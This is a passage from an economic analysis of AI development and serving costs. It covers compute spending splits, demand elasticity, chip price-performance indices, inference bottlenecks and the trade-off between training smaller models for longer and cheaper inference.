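| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

"Final run" includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12%. The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain, because Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for it in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix.

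These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because jobs crash or wait for someone to fix them, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

The experiments matter for prices because competitors can skip some of them. A company behind the leaders can read their papers, train on their models' outputs or benefit from knowing that a result is possible. Denain and Wu expected such companies to devote more of their R&D compute to final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the idea is right, part of the fall in the price of a fixed level of capability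 comes from sellers who didn't pay for the exploration that made their products possible.

Final training runs can get cheaper while development as a whole gets more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher.

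### The accounts for 2026

Anthropic's prospectus is the best recent evidence on the split of compute between research and serving. Dividing each kind of compute by revenue shows how large it is relative to what customers pay.

| Compute per dollar of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $0.88 | $0.15 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.10 | $0.04 |
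| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.03 | $0.36 |
| **All compute** | **$2.01** | **$0.55** |

*Calculated from dollar amounts in Tom's Hardware. The second and third rows rest on its estimates, and the first may include some costs other than compute.*

Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in the year, to at least $5.93 billion, but fell sharply relative to revenue, which rose 14-fold. Serving costs rose only 2.3-fold. Either Claude became far cheaper to run per dollar of sales or Anthropic's markup widened, and its accounts don't show which. Anthropic also reported that demand exceeded its available compute, and Tom's Hardware infers that this shortage held serving costs down. The company runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it allocates the cost, so the reported split between serving and other uses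 depends partly on its own accounting choices.

Anthropic's amended prospectus supports Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the bill for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, and subtracting the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that compute spending has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic's growth has been uneven. Its spending reached $7.33 billion in 2025, which Reuters describes as a threefold rise on 2024, so it must have grown more than fivefold in 2024.

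OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. That is roughly consistent with a separate leak, reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which put OpenAI's audited 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Some of those payments may have been for things other than compute.

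### Spreading development over queries

Suppose a developer spends $400 million on a model's final training run, about the estimate for GPT-4.5, and nine times as much on everything that led up to it, close to OpenAI's ratio in 2024. Suppose also that each query costs one cent to serve. The total cost per query then depends on how many queries the model handles before a newer one replaces it.

| Queries over the model's life | Serving only | With the final run | With all development |
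|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 cent | 41 cents | $4.01 |
| 10 billion | 1 cent | 5 cents | 41 cents |
| 100 billion | 1 cent | 1.4 cents | 5 cents |
| 1 trillion | 1 cent | 1.04 cents | 1.4 cents |

Leaving out the experiments lowers the estimated cost per query as much as assuming ten times as many queries. Two analysts could both arrive at 5 cents per query, one by counting only the final run and assuming 10 billion queries, the other by including the experiments and assuming 100 billion.

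A growing market lowers the full cost per query even without technical progress. Suppose the model handles 100 billion queries at a full cost of 5 cents each, with 1 cent for serving and 4 cents for development. Its successor costs three times as much to develop but handles ten times as many queries, at the same serving cost. The full cost per query falls to 2.2 cents. If the developer sets its prices to recover that cost, customers pay a smaller markup over the cost of serving.

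It isn't obvious which experiments belong to which model, because an idea that fails this year may work in the next model, and one good result may benefit several products. Anthropic's figure of 36 cents of development spending per dollar of revenue also compares sales of existing models with spending on future ones. Dividing the roughly $1.20 billion that Anthropic spent on development a year earlier by the same 2026 revenue gives only 7 cents. A year is longer than the one-quarter lag that Denain and Wu assume, so the two figures are better read as rough ends of a range.

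This spending does not determine what a developer should charge for the next query, because the development money and much of the money for chips are already spent or committed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity. An extra query costs little more than electricity when chips are idle, but when they are fully used it takes time from research or another customer, and its real cost is the value of that time.

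### Why bills rise when prices fall

When a unit gets cheaper, people buy more of it. If they buy enough more, total spending goes up, an outcome known as the Jevons paradox after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The general name is the rebound effect, and its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity:

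**Growth in use = (fall in price)^elasticity**

**Growth in spending = (fall in price)^(elasticity − 1)**

If the price falls tenfold and the elasticity is 0.5, use rises about threefold and spending drops by two thirds. At an elasticity of 1.5, use rises 32-fold and spending triples. At exactly 1, spending stays the same.

A developer gains from a price cut only if the price elasticity of demand is somewhat more than 1. If a query costs one cent to serve and the developer halves its price from ten cents to five, each query contributes four cents to development costs instead of nine. Use has to grow to 2.25 times its previous level to make up the difference, which requires an elasticity of about 1.17.

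Epoch AI argued in an essay that AI companies would need more chips, contrary to what many commentators predicted after DeepSeek's cheaply trained models appeared. The essay rejected a simple appeal to the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency gains increase total use. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency gains reduce total use, and better fuel economy in cars mainly saves fuel. The essay focused instead on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI as it gets cheaper. While AI is a small part of the economy, this nearly equals the price elasticity of demand.

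When methods improve, developers can train bigger models because each FLOP achieves more, and customers can use AI for work that people used to do. The essay's evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This refutes the claim that efficiency always cuts spending, but it can't show that efficiency caused the rise, because investors might have put in the money anyway.

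The history of spending on ordinary computers is a reason not to assume the trend will continue. That spending rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000 as computing became vastly cheaper. The share then fell even though prices kept falling, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch's essay predicts that AI will avoid this decline if it can replace workers across many jobs, since wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%. If AI stalls at the level of a good chatbot, the essay predicts that demand will become saturated and further efficiency gains will reduce spending.

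So far, spending has risen. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew 450%. Buying 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price means spending 2.75 times as much. If the lower price were the only cause of the growth in use, the elasticity of demand would be about 2.5. Rogelberg also reports that token prices have fallen over 90% since 2023 and that spending has doubled since late 2025, but these figures cover different periods, so they don't give an elasticity.

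Sellers' revenue shows the same trend. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. The level is imprecise because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Spending on chips is growing more slowly, at about 1.7-fold a year, because the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, according to Epoch AI. Cloud companies' capital spending is a less precise guide because some of it goes on leases and power contracts for future capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts it at nearly $700 billion for the year.

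An elasticity of 2.5 is almost certainly too high, because price wasn't the only thing that changed. Bain's analysts attribute the extra tokens partly to companies moving to newer models and giving them harder jobs. People would have bought more of a better product even at the old price. A better test would compare the use of one unchanged model before and after a price cut, such as GPT-5.6 Luna's, and account for customers who switched from other models.

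Budgets also limit how much usage grows when prices fall. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. For an employee who always reaches the cap, the elasticity is 1, because spending stays fixed and halving the token price doubles the tokens it buys.

Supply may limit the growth in AI use. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold, though they caution that the two are hard to compare. If the gap is real, sellers must ration tokens or raise prices. Spending could then keep growing because compute is scarce, and the revenue figures would look like a rebound even though prices had not fallen.

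## Measuring the hardware contribution

When a chip does more arithmetic per dollar, every model gets cheaper to run on it. To measure how much of the fall in AI prices this explains, an analyst needs a price index for computing. Most of the improvement comes from new chips, so the index has to capture what buyers gain by switching from one product to another, as a price index for models does.

### Building the index

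Written as a formula, Epoch AI's measure for the chips sold in a quarter is:

**Performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)**

Suppose buyers purchase ten old chips at $20,000 each and ten new ones at $40,000 each, and a new chip is four times as fast. They spend $600,000 and get the performance of 50 old chips, or $12,000 per old chip's worth of performance. The average dollar therefore buys 1.67 times as much performance as it did when only the old chip was on sale. A dollar spent on the new chip buys twice as much, so the average rises toward 2 times as the new chip's share of spending grows.

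The inflation-adjusted series covers 24 chips. Epoch AI estimates how many of each were sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, takes their peak speeds from the manufacturers' specifications, assigns each chip a typical purchase price and converts the spending into 2025 dollars. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the twelve quarterly values gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The interval comes from resampling the data and doesn't cover errors in the chip prices, for which Epoch AI publishes no intervals.

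Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB200 and GB300. Because growth was so uneven, the fitted line starts well below the first quarter's actual value, and the fitted rate of 49% a year overstates the total rise. At that rate, performance per dollar would have tripled between the first and last quarters, but the quarterly values rose only 2.5-fold, or about 40% a year.

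### How much comes from switching chips

Epoch AI publishes each chip's performance per dollar and the amount spent on it, so anyone can recompute the average. The table below shows performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, and spending in billions of 2025 dollars. Multiplying the two gives the performance bought.

| Chip | Early 2024: spending | Performance per dollar | Performance bought | Late 2025: spending | Performance per dollar | Performance bought |
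|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 | – | – | – |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 16.14 | 0.89 | 14.36 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Nvidia GB200 | – | – | – | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.30 |
| Nvidia GB300 | – | – | – | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.63 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.06 | 4.19 | 0.25 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.87 |
| Google TPU v6e | – | – | – | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.58 |
| Other | 4.49 | 1.34 | 6.02 | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.78 |
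| **All chips** | **22.44** | **0.94** | **21.18** | **60.12** | **2.32** | **139.77** |

*First quarter of 2024 and last quarter of 2025. Totals may differ slightly from the sum of the rows because of rounding.*

Average performance per dollar rose from 0.94 (21.18 ÷ 22.44) at the start of the period to 2.32 (139.77 ÷ 60.12) at the end, a factor of about 2.5. The H100's performance per dollar rose by only 12%. The H100 and H200 received 72% of spending in early 2024 but 1% by late 2025, when the two Blackwell chips received 79%.

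To separate the two effects, we can hold buyers' spending shares at their early 2024 levels. The H100 then rises to 1.00, and the other chips gain about 4.5%, as Trainium2 did. This raises the average by 10%, to 1.04. The remaining factor of 2.2 came from buyers switching chips.

That split partly reflects how Epoch AI built the series. The H100's modelled price falls from $28,000 in 2024 to $26,000 in 2025, but every other chip keeps one price throughout. Trainium2's 4.5% gain therefore comes entirely from inflation, which makes a fixed price smaller in 2025 dollars. If sellers discounted older chips, the series would not include the discounts, and the true contribution of price cuts would be larger than 10%.

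The average also covers only new purchases, while providers serve customers on chips bought over several years. Adding up everything in Epoch AI's table since the start of 2023 gives a rough average for the whole stock.

| Measure (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Early 2024 | Late 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 alone | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.12-fold |
| All chips bought since 2023 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 1.78-fold |
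| Chips bought that quarter, without Trainium2 and TPU v6e | 0.93 | 2.18 | 2.33-fold |
| Chips bought that quarter | 0.94 | 2.32 | 2.46-fold |

The whole stock of chips improved 1.78-fold, or about 39% a year, compared with 67% a year for new purchases over the same seven quarters. Even the lower rate probably overstates the improvement in chips in service, because Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, before data centres have had time to install them.

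Epoch AI's older estimate of growth in performance per dollar was about 30% a year. Its *Machine Learning Hardware* database, which compares individual chips, uses datasheet speeds and launch prices. A trend through such a list gives a chip that sold a few thousand units the same weight as one that sold millions, so it describes what manufacturers released. The newer series tracks purchases instead, and it happens to cover a period in which nearly all buyers switched to a different chip generation.

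A longer period can give a high rate too. The GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which also works out at roughly 49% a year over nine years. But this compares only two chips, and the GB300 is the best value of any Nvidia chip in the quarterly table.

Over three years, growth of 30% a year multiplies performance per dollar by 2.2, and growth of 49% multiplies it by 3.3. An analyst who uses the lower rate must attribute 1.5 times as much of the price fall to other causes.

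### Choices that change the rate

Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* excludes servers, networking and buildings from its prices, and notes that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the rated maximum of its chips. Including these other costs can raise or lower the measured rate of improvement in performance per dollar. If a new chip costs twice as much as the old one but needs the same server and building, performance per dollar improves faster for the whole system than for the chip alone. It may improve more slowly if the new chip also needs liquid cooling and expensive cabling.

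*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides a cross-check at the level of whole systems. It found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, growing about 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar therefore rose by about a third each year, close to Epoch AI's older figure for chips. The paper came out in April 2025, so it mostly predates the shift to Blackwell. Its sample also consists of record-setting machines, whose builders may pay extra to have them early.

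Running costs matter too. The hypothetical chip introduced earlier cost $1.50 an hour to own and 30 cents an hour to run. If performance per purchase dollar rises 49% and the running cost per FLOP stays the same, the total cost per FLOP falls by 27%, so performance per total dollar rises only 38%. Newer chips usually also do more arithmetic per unit of electricity, so the true gain would lie between 38% and 49%.

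Without an inflation adjustment, Epoch AI's growth rate is 45% instead of 49%. Model providers publish their prices in ordinary dollars, so 45% is the better match for an unadjusted price series.

Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay a manufacturing partner to supply them. Epoch AI uses that procurement cost, which is why Trainium2 and the TPU v6e look so much better than anything from Nvidia. A customer who rents a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin, so outside buyers can't get the advantage shown in the table. Leaving out those two chips reduces the rise from 2.46-fold to 2.33-fold, although the "other" group still contains older and newer TPUs. The distortion would grow if in-house chips took a larger share of spending, because part of the rise in the average would then come from excluding Nvidia's profit.

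The price of every Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia cut its prices under pressure from competitors, the index would show better hardware even though no chip had changed. The index therefore combines engineering progress with changes in chipmakers' margins.

The number format affects the comparison because chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Epoch AI scores a chip by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers therefore gets the same score in both formats. But a provider that can run its model in 4 bits instead of 8 without losing accuracy gets twice as many operations from the same chip. The score excludes that gain, so an analyst who uses it will attribute the saving to something other than hardware.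 The gain comes from both hardware and research, because the chip has to support the 4-bit format and it takes research to make a model work with such coarse numbers.

Finally, the speeds are peak values from a specification sheet. Measured speeds would be more realistic, but they improve with software as well as with chips. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, which covers the latest round of an industry benchmark for training speed, reports that software tuning on unchanged hardware made AMD's systems about 20% faster and Nvidia's 20% to 85% faster, depending on the model. In an index of measured speed, those gains would look like better chips.

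### Why peak speed misleads for inference

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results in a memory area called the KV cache. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading the user's KV cache and the model's parameters for each token. Prefill makes heavy use of the chip's arithmetic units, while decoding mostly uses its memory bandwidth.

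*Is a compute crunch coming?*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one full read takes 0.87 milliseconds. Reading each user's cache adds about 0.0005 milliseconds. For 100 users, generating all 1,000 tokens takes about 920 milliseconds of memory traffic but only about 30 milliseconds of arithmetic. Doubling the memory bandwidth would therefore nearly halve the decoding time, while doubling the FLOP per second would not reduce it.

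The balance changes as the provider adds users, because they share each read of the parameters. A provider can also use the idle arithmetic units to process new prompts while other answers are being written. With both effects included, the essay estimates that arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 simultaneous users. Real systems fall short of these ideal speeds. Fitting the model to 111 measured runs of a slightly older Kimi model gave 65% of peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of peak bandwidth, and the 30% includes time spent sending data between chips. These losses cut the estimated output of a rack by more than a third.

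Nvidia's H200 shows how much a specification sheet can leave out. It does arithmetic exactly as fast as the H100 but has more memory and faster memory. Four comparisons of the two chips give quite different results:

| What is compared | H200 relative to H100 |
|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 1.0 |
| General throughput, according to Amazon's cloud guidance | about 1.1 |
| Throughput on Llama 70B, a mid-sized open-weight model | up to 1.9 |
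| Modelled capacity for long coding-agent sessions | about 3 |

Amazon's figures appear in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), and the Llama figure appears in Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's essay. The last row follows from Epoch AI's new inference index. Epoch AI's price series combines the H100 and H200 and uses the H100's specifications for both, so it omits what a buyer gains from the H200's better memory.

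The cost of a token also depends on how fast the customer wants it. Nexithon Technologies describes test results for a rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell. Serving 1,536 requests at once, the rack produced 48,929 tokens a second in total, or 32 per user. With five requests, the same type of system produced 804 tokens a second in total, or 161 per user. The busy system makes about 60 times as many tokens from similar equipment, so each costs roughly a sixtieth as much, but one request in ten took more than nine seconds to produce its first token. A provider can therefore use better chips to make answers faster instead of cheaper, and a price per token won't reflect that improvement.

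Storage and scheduling can matter as much as a new generation of chips. WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, using 512 simultaneous coding sessions. With everything kept in the chips' own memory, 60% of the server's prefill work repeated text it had already processed earlier in a session. Adding a shared store on ordinary flash drives avoided much of that work and raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. Nexithon Technologies reports these results too, and they deserve some caution because WEKA sells this kind of storage. Still, a provider that made the change would cut its cost per unit of output by more than two thirds with no change in chip performance per dollar.

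### The Inference Performance Index

Memory and connections between chips require a separate index, and Epoch AI published one in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by how well they run AI models, including the effects of memory and communication. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once for an AI agent, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press article. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. This resembles a long coding session, in which the agent keeps returning to the same files and instructions.

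On this measure, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 but does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Part of the difference comes from how the chips are connected. A GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of the closely related B300 in a group of eight. If a GB300 cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as an H100, its capacity per dollar would be 12 to 17 times as high, compared with 2.3 times in the price series based on peak speed.

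A gain that large applies only to work like the index's test case. Few customers ran agents with 262,000 tokens of context in 2023, and the H100 is particularly bad at such work because its memory is limited. A multiple-choice science question with a short prompt needs little cache, so the hardware gain for a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond is probably much closer to the gain suggested by peak speed. Anyone measuring the hardware part of a price decline should use chip performance on the same kind of task that the price covers.

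Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with sales estimates for all AI chips. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total stock of chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in its capacity for this agentic work (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) and 2.6-fold in its peak 8-bit computing capacity. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures improvement per dollar. Dividing the first by the second shows that, for the same amount of peak arithmetic, the stock could serve about 1.8 times as many agent requests as a year before.

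Agentic capacity per unit of arithmetic rose less for new chips than for the whole stock. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, while Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year. That suggests capacity per unit of arithmetic rose about 1.3-fold, though the 2.5 is a trend, not a measurement for that year. The difference makes sense because Blackwell chips already took 60% of spending in the second quarter of 2025, while the stock still consisted largely of older chips. Future gains should be smaller. Moving from an H200 to a GB300 multiplies modelled capacity by eight, but moving from a GB300 to Nvidia's VR200 multiplies it by only about 2.2.

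According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the index gives the calculated potential of the hardware and leaves out the maturity of the software. These gains therefore don't include better software, which affects how an analyst can use them. In a check with the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput. Nexithon Technologies gives a less detailed account of the growth figures, commenting that memory, the type of work and serving software now matter as much as the chips' raw power. That comment makes software sound like part of the measured gain, which contradicts the fuller account.

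The index doesn't count software improvements over time, but it assumes that software uses each chip fully. That assumption could favour new chips. Suppose programmers have had years to tune the H100 and it reaches 80% of its potential, while the GB300 reaches 50%. The GB300's real advantage is then about 16-fold instead of 25-fold. As its software improves, its costs will fall further, and that saving will come from software because the chip hasn't changed.

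InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead measures chips together with the software that serves the models, including on long coding-agent sessions, according to the firm's *About InferenceX*. This gives a better estimate of what a provider can achieve today. To isolate the effect of hardware, an analyst would have to compare old and new chips running software of similar quality, and to isolate the effect of software, they would have to compare results from the same chip at two dates.

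### When computing becomes scarce

Better chips lower the cost of producing computation, but they lower its price only if there are enough of them. Suppose a new chip does the work of three H100s and costs its owner $3 an hour to buy and run. If anyone can get as many as they want, competition brings its rent down toward $3. An H100 does a third as much, so nobody will pay more than $1 an hour for it.

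Now suppose chips are in short supply and customers will pay $2 for an hour of H100 work, the rent Erdil assumed. The H100 rents for $2 and the new chip for $6. A provider that rents its chips pays the same per FLOP as before the new chip came out, and the chip's owner earns an extra $3 an hour. Nvidia could take some of that $3 by raising the chip's price, and memory makers could take some of Nvidia's gain by charging it more. A purchase-price index would then show slower progress even if the engineering had advanced as planned.

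Epoch AI's price series can't show how far this happened in 2026, because it ends in 2025, excludes rents and has no separate price for memory. The evidence for scarcity is indirect. Anthropic cut customers' usage limits at peak hours and offered incentives for off-peak use. Token demand also seems to be growing much faster than supply, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes from this that large models will get more expensive per token and that ordinary users will move to smaller ones.

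The growth in tokens is weak evidence for that conclusion. Many of the extra tokens may come from small models that need little computing, and some of the growth came from price cuts. The essay acknowledges both problems. Usage limits are stronger evidence, since a company with idle chips would have little reason to turn customers away at busy times, but they don't show how much more customers would have paid.

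During a chip shortage, estimates of hardware progress can differ considerably depending on whether analysts value chips at their purchase price or their rental price. An analyst using purchase prices would find fast hardware progress and a wide margin between the provider's price and the cost of the chips. Using rental prices for the same year would show little hardware progress and an ordinary margin, because the gain from better chips would have gone to their owners.

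## How training compute can be exchanged for cheaper inference

Better chips lower the cost of each FLOP. A developer can also reduce the number of FLOP needed to generate each token, without a new algorithm, by training a small model on enough extra text to match a bigger one, as in case B earlier. Researchers call this overtraining because the developer trains the small model well past the point where using the same compute to train a larger model would have given better performance.

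### What a smaller model costs to train

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the results, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they built according to it:

**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited size and B/D^β is the penalty for limited data. The loss is the sum of E and these two penalties, so a developer can offset a smaller model's larger size penalty by training it on more data.

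Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. Each token takes 2N FLOP, the same as in inference, plus another 4N to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training the same model on more data therefore costs more but doesn't change the cost of inference.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original runs from a published chart and refitted the constants, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original fit was off because the fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants added to the error.

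A model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a size penalty of 0.0815 and a data penalty of 0.0752, so its loss is 0.1567 above E. Halving the model multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, to 0.1037. To keep the same loss, the data penalty has to fall to 0.0530, which takes 2.6 times as much data. The same calculation for a quarter-size model gives the last row.

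| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | Inference FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ (1.3×) | 0.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 30.8 × 10²³ (5.2×) | 0.35 × 10¹¹ |

The first halving of model size adds 30% to the training compute, and the second multiplies the resulting total by four. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds 0.1567, so no amount of data can make up for it. With these constants, a model that starts with the best balance of size and data can be shrunk to about 15% of its original size before extra data can no longer compensate.

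### When the smaller model pays for itself

The smaller model saves 2(N₁ − N₂) FLOP on every token it serves and costs an extra 6(N₂D₂ − N₁D₁) FLOP to train. The two are equal at:

**Break-even tokens = 3 × (N₂D₂ − N₁D₁) ÷ (N₁ − N₂)**

The half-size model breaks even with the original at 2.5 trillion tokens, and the quarter-size model does so at 24 trillion. By then the half-size model is cheaper than both, and it remains the cheapest until about 66 trillion tokens, when the quarter-size model overtakes it.

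| Tokens served | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion | 17.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | **7.3** | 8.4 | 31.2 |
| 10 trillion | 19.9 | **14.7** | 34.3 |
| 100 trillion | 145.9 | 77.7 | **65.8** |

*Training plus inference, in 10²³ FLOP. The cheapest option in each row is in bold.*

According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. A single model that generated all of them would reach 2.5 trillion tokens in 25 days and 66 trillion in almost two years, by which time a newer model would probably have replaced it.

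A smaller model breaks even sooner in dollars than in FLOP, because chips usually achieve lower utilisation when generating text than when training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) divides each kind of FLOP by the utilisation it achieves, assuming 50% for training and for reading prompts, and 1% for generating output. At those values, a FLOP of output costs 50 times as much as a FLOP of training, and the half-size model breaks even after about 50 billion output tokens. If output utilisation is 10%, which is more realistic for a busy provider, it takes about 500 billion.

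Sardana and colleagues also solved for the best model size at a given demand. A developer that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens saves 17% of its total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. If it wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, it saves 28% by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data. These savings may be too high because the calculations use the original Chinchilla constants, which imply that extra data is more effective than the refit does. The calculations also assume that the developer can forecast demand before training.

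*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) cites a comparison between two model families, Cerebras-GPT, which followed the Chinchilla proportions, and Pythia, which trained for longer. Cerebras-GPT used less total compute until about 200 billion tokens had been served, after which Pythia used less. Developers have since trained models on far more data per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

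### How far the formula stretches

The original experiments behind the formula used models from 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters and datasets from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The half-size model in the example is about twice as large as the largest model in those experiments, and its dataset is seven times as large as their largest dataset. The quarter-size model needs 59 times as much data as the experiments' largest dataset contained.

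Small changes in the fit matter a great deal at that distance. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with unusually high loss, and they also published the constants they got with those runs included. Three sets of constants, all derived from the same experiments, give these answers:

| Constants | Half-size model | Quarter-size model |
|---|---|---|
| Refit without the five outliers | 3.6 trillion tokens, 1.3× training compute | 29 trillion tokens, 5.2× |
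| Refit with the five outliers | 8.6 trillion tokens, 3.1× | No amount of data is enough |
| Original constants, unrounded | 2.6 trillion tokens, 0.9× | 6.7 trillion tokens, 1.2× |

With the original constants, the half-size model even takes less compute to train than the model it replaces. This is because those constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is optimal, which contradicts the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used, so the last row is the least reliable. In the other two rows, the first halving takes a manageable amount of extra training compute, but the second could take a large amount or be impossible.

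Sardana and colleagues tested long training with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. They take this as evidence against de Vries's proposal that a model below a critical size, about 30% of the original, can never match the original. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because under the formula a small model's loss also keeps falling forever but never goes below a minimum for that model.

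They also found, more usefully for cost estimates, that formulas fitted only to runs of ordinary length overstate how much extra data helps in very long runs. The true token counts for the two smaller models are therefore probably higher than those from the refit.

Later work supports the formula's advice on balancing model size and data more strongly than its predictions for models trained on far more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original method in several ways and got much the same advice. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) fitted a law that also accounts for the model's shape, and found that the law needed data from overtrained models to fit well. *Skaling* (2026) combines size and data in a different formula. When this formula was fitted to one large set of runs and applied to larger datasets, its error was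 less than half that of the Chinchilla formula, but the two errors were almost equal at the points furthest from the fitted data.

### Distillation

In ordinary training, the model learns from the one token that came next. In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) also gives a probability for every token that could have come next, and the smaller model (the student) learns to match those probabilities. Each training token carries more information, so the student can reach a given loss with fewer tokens.

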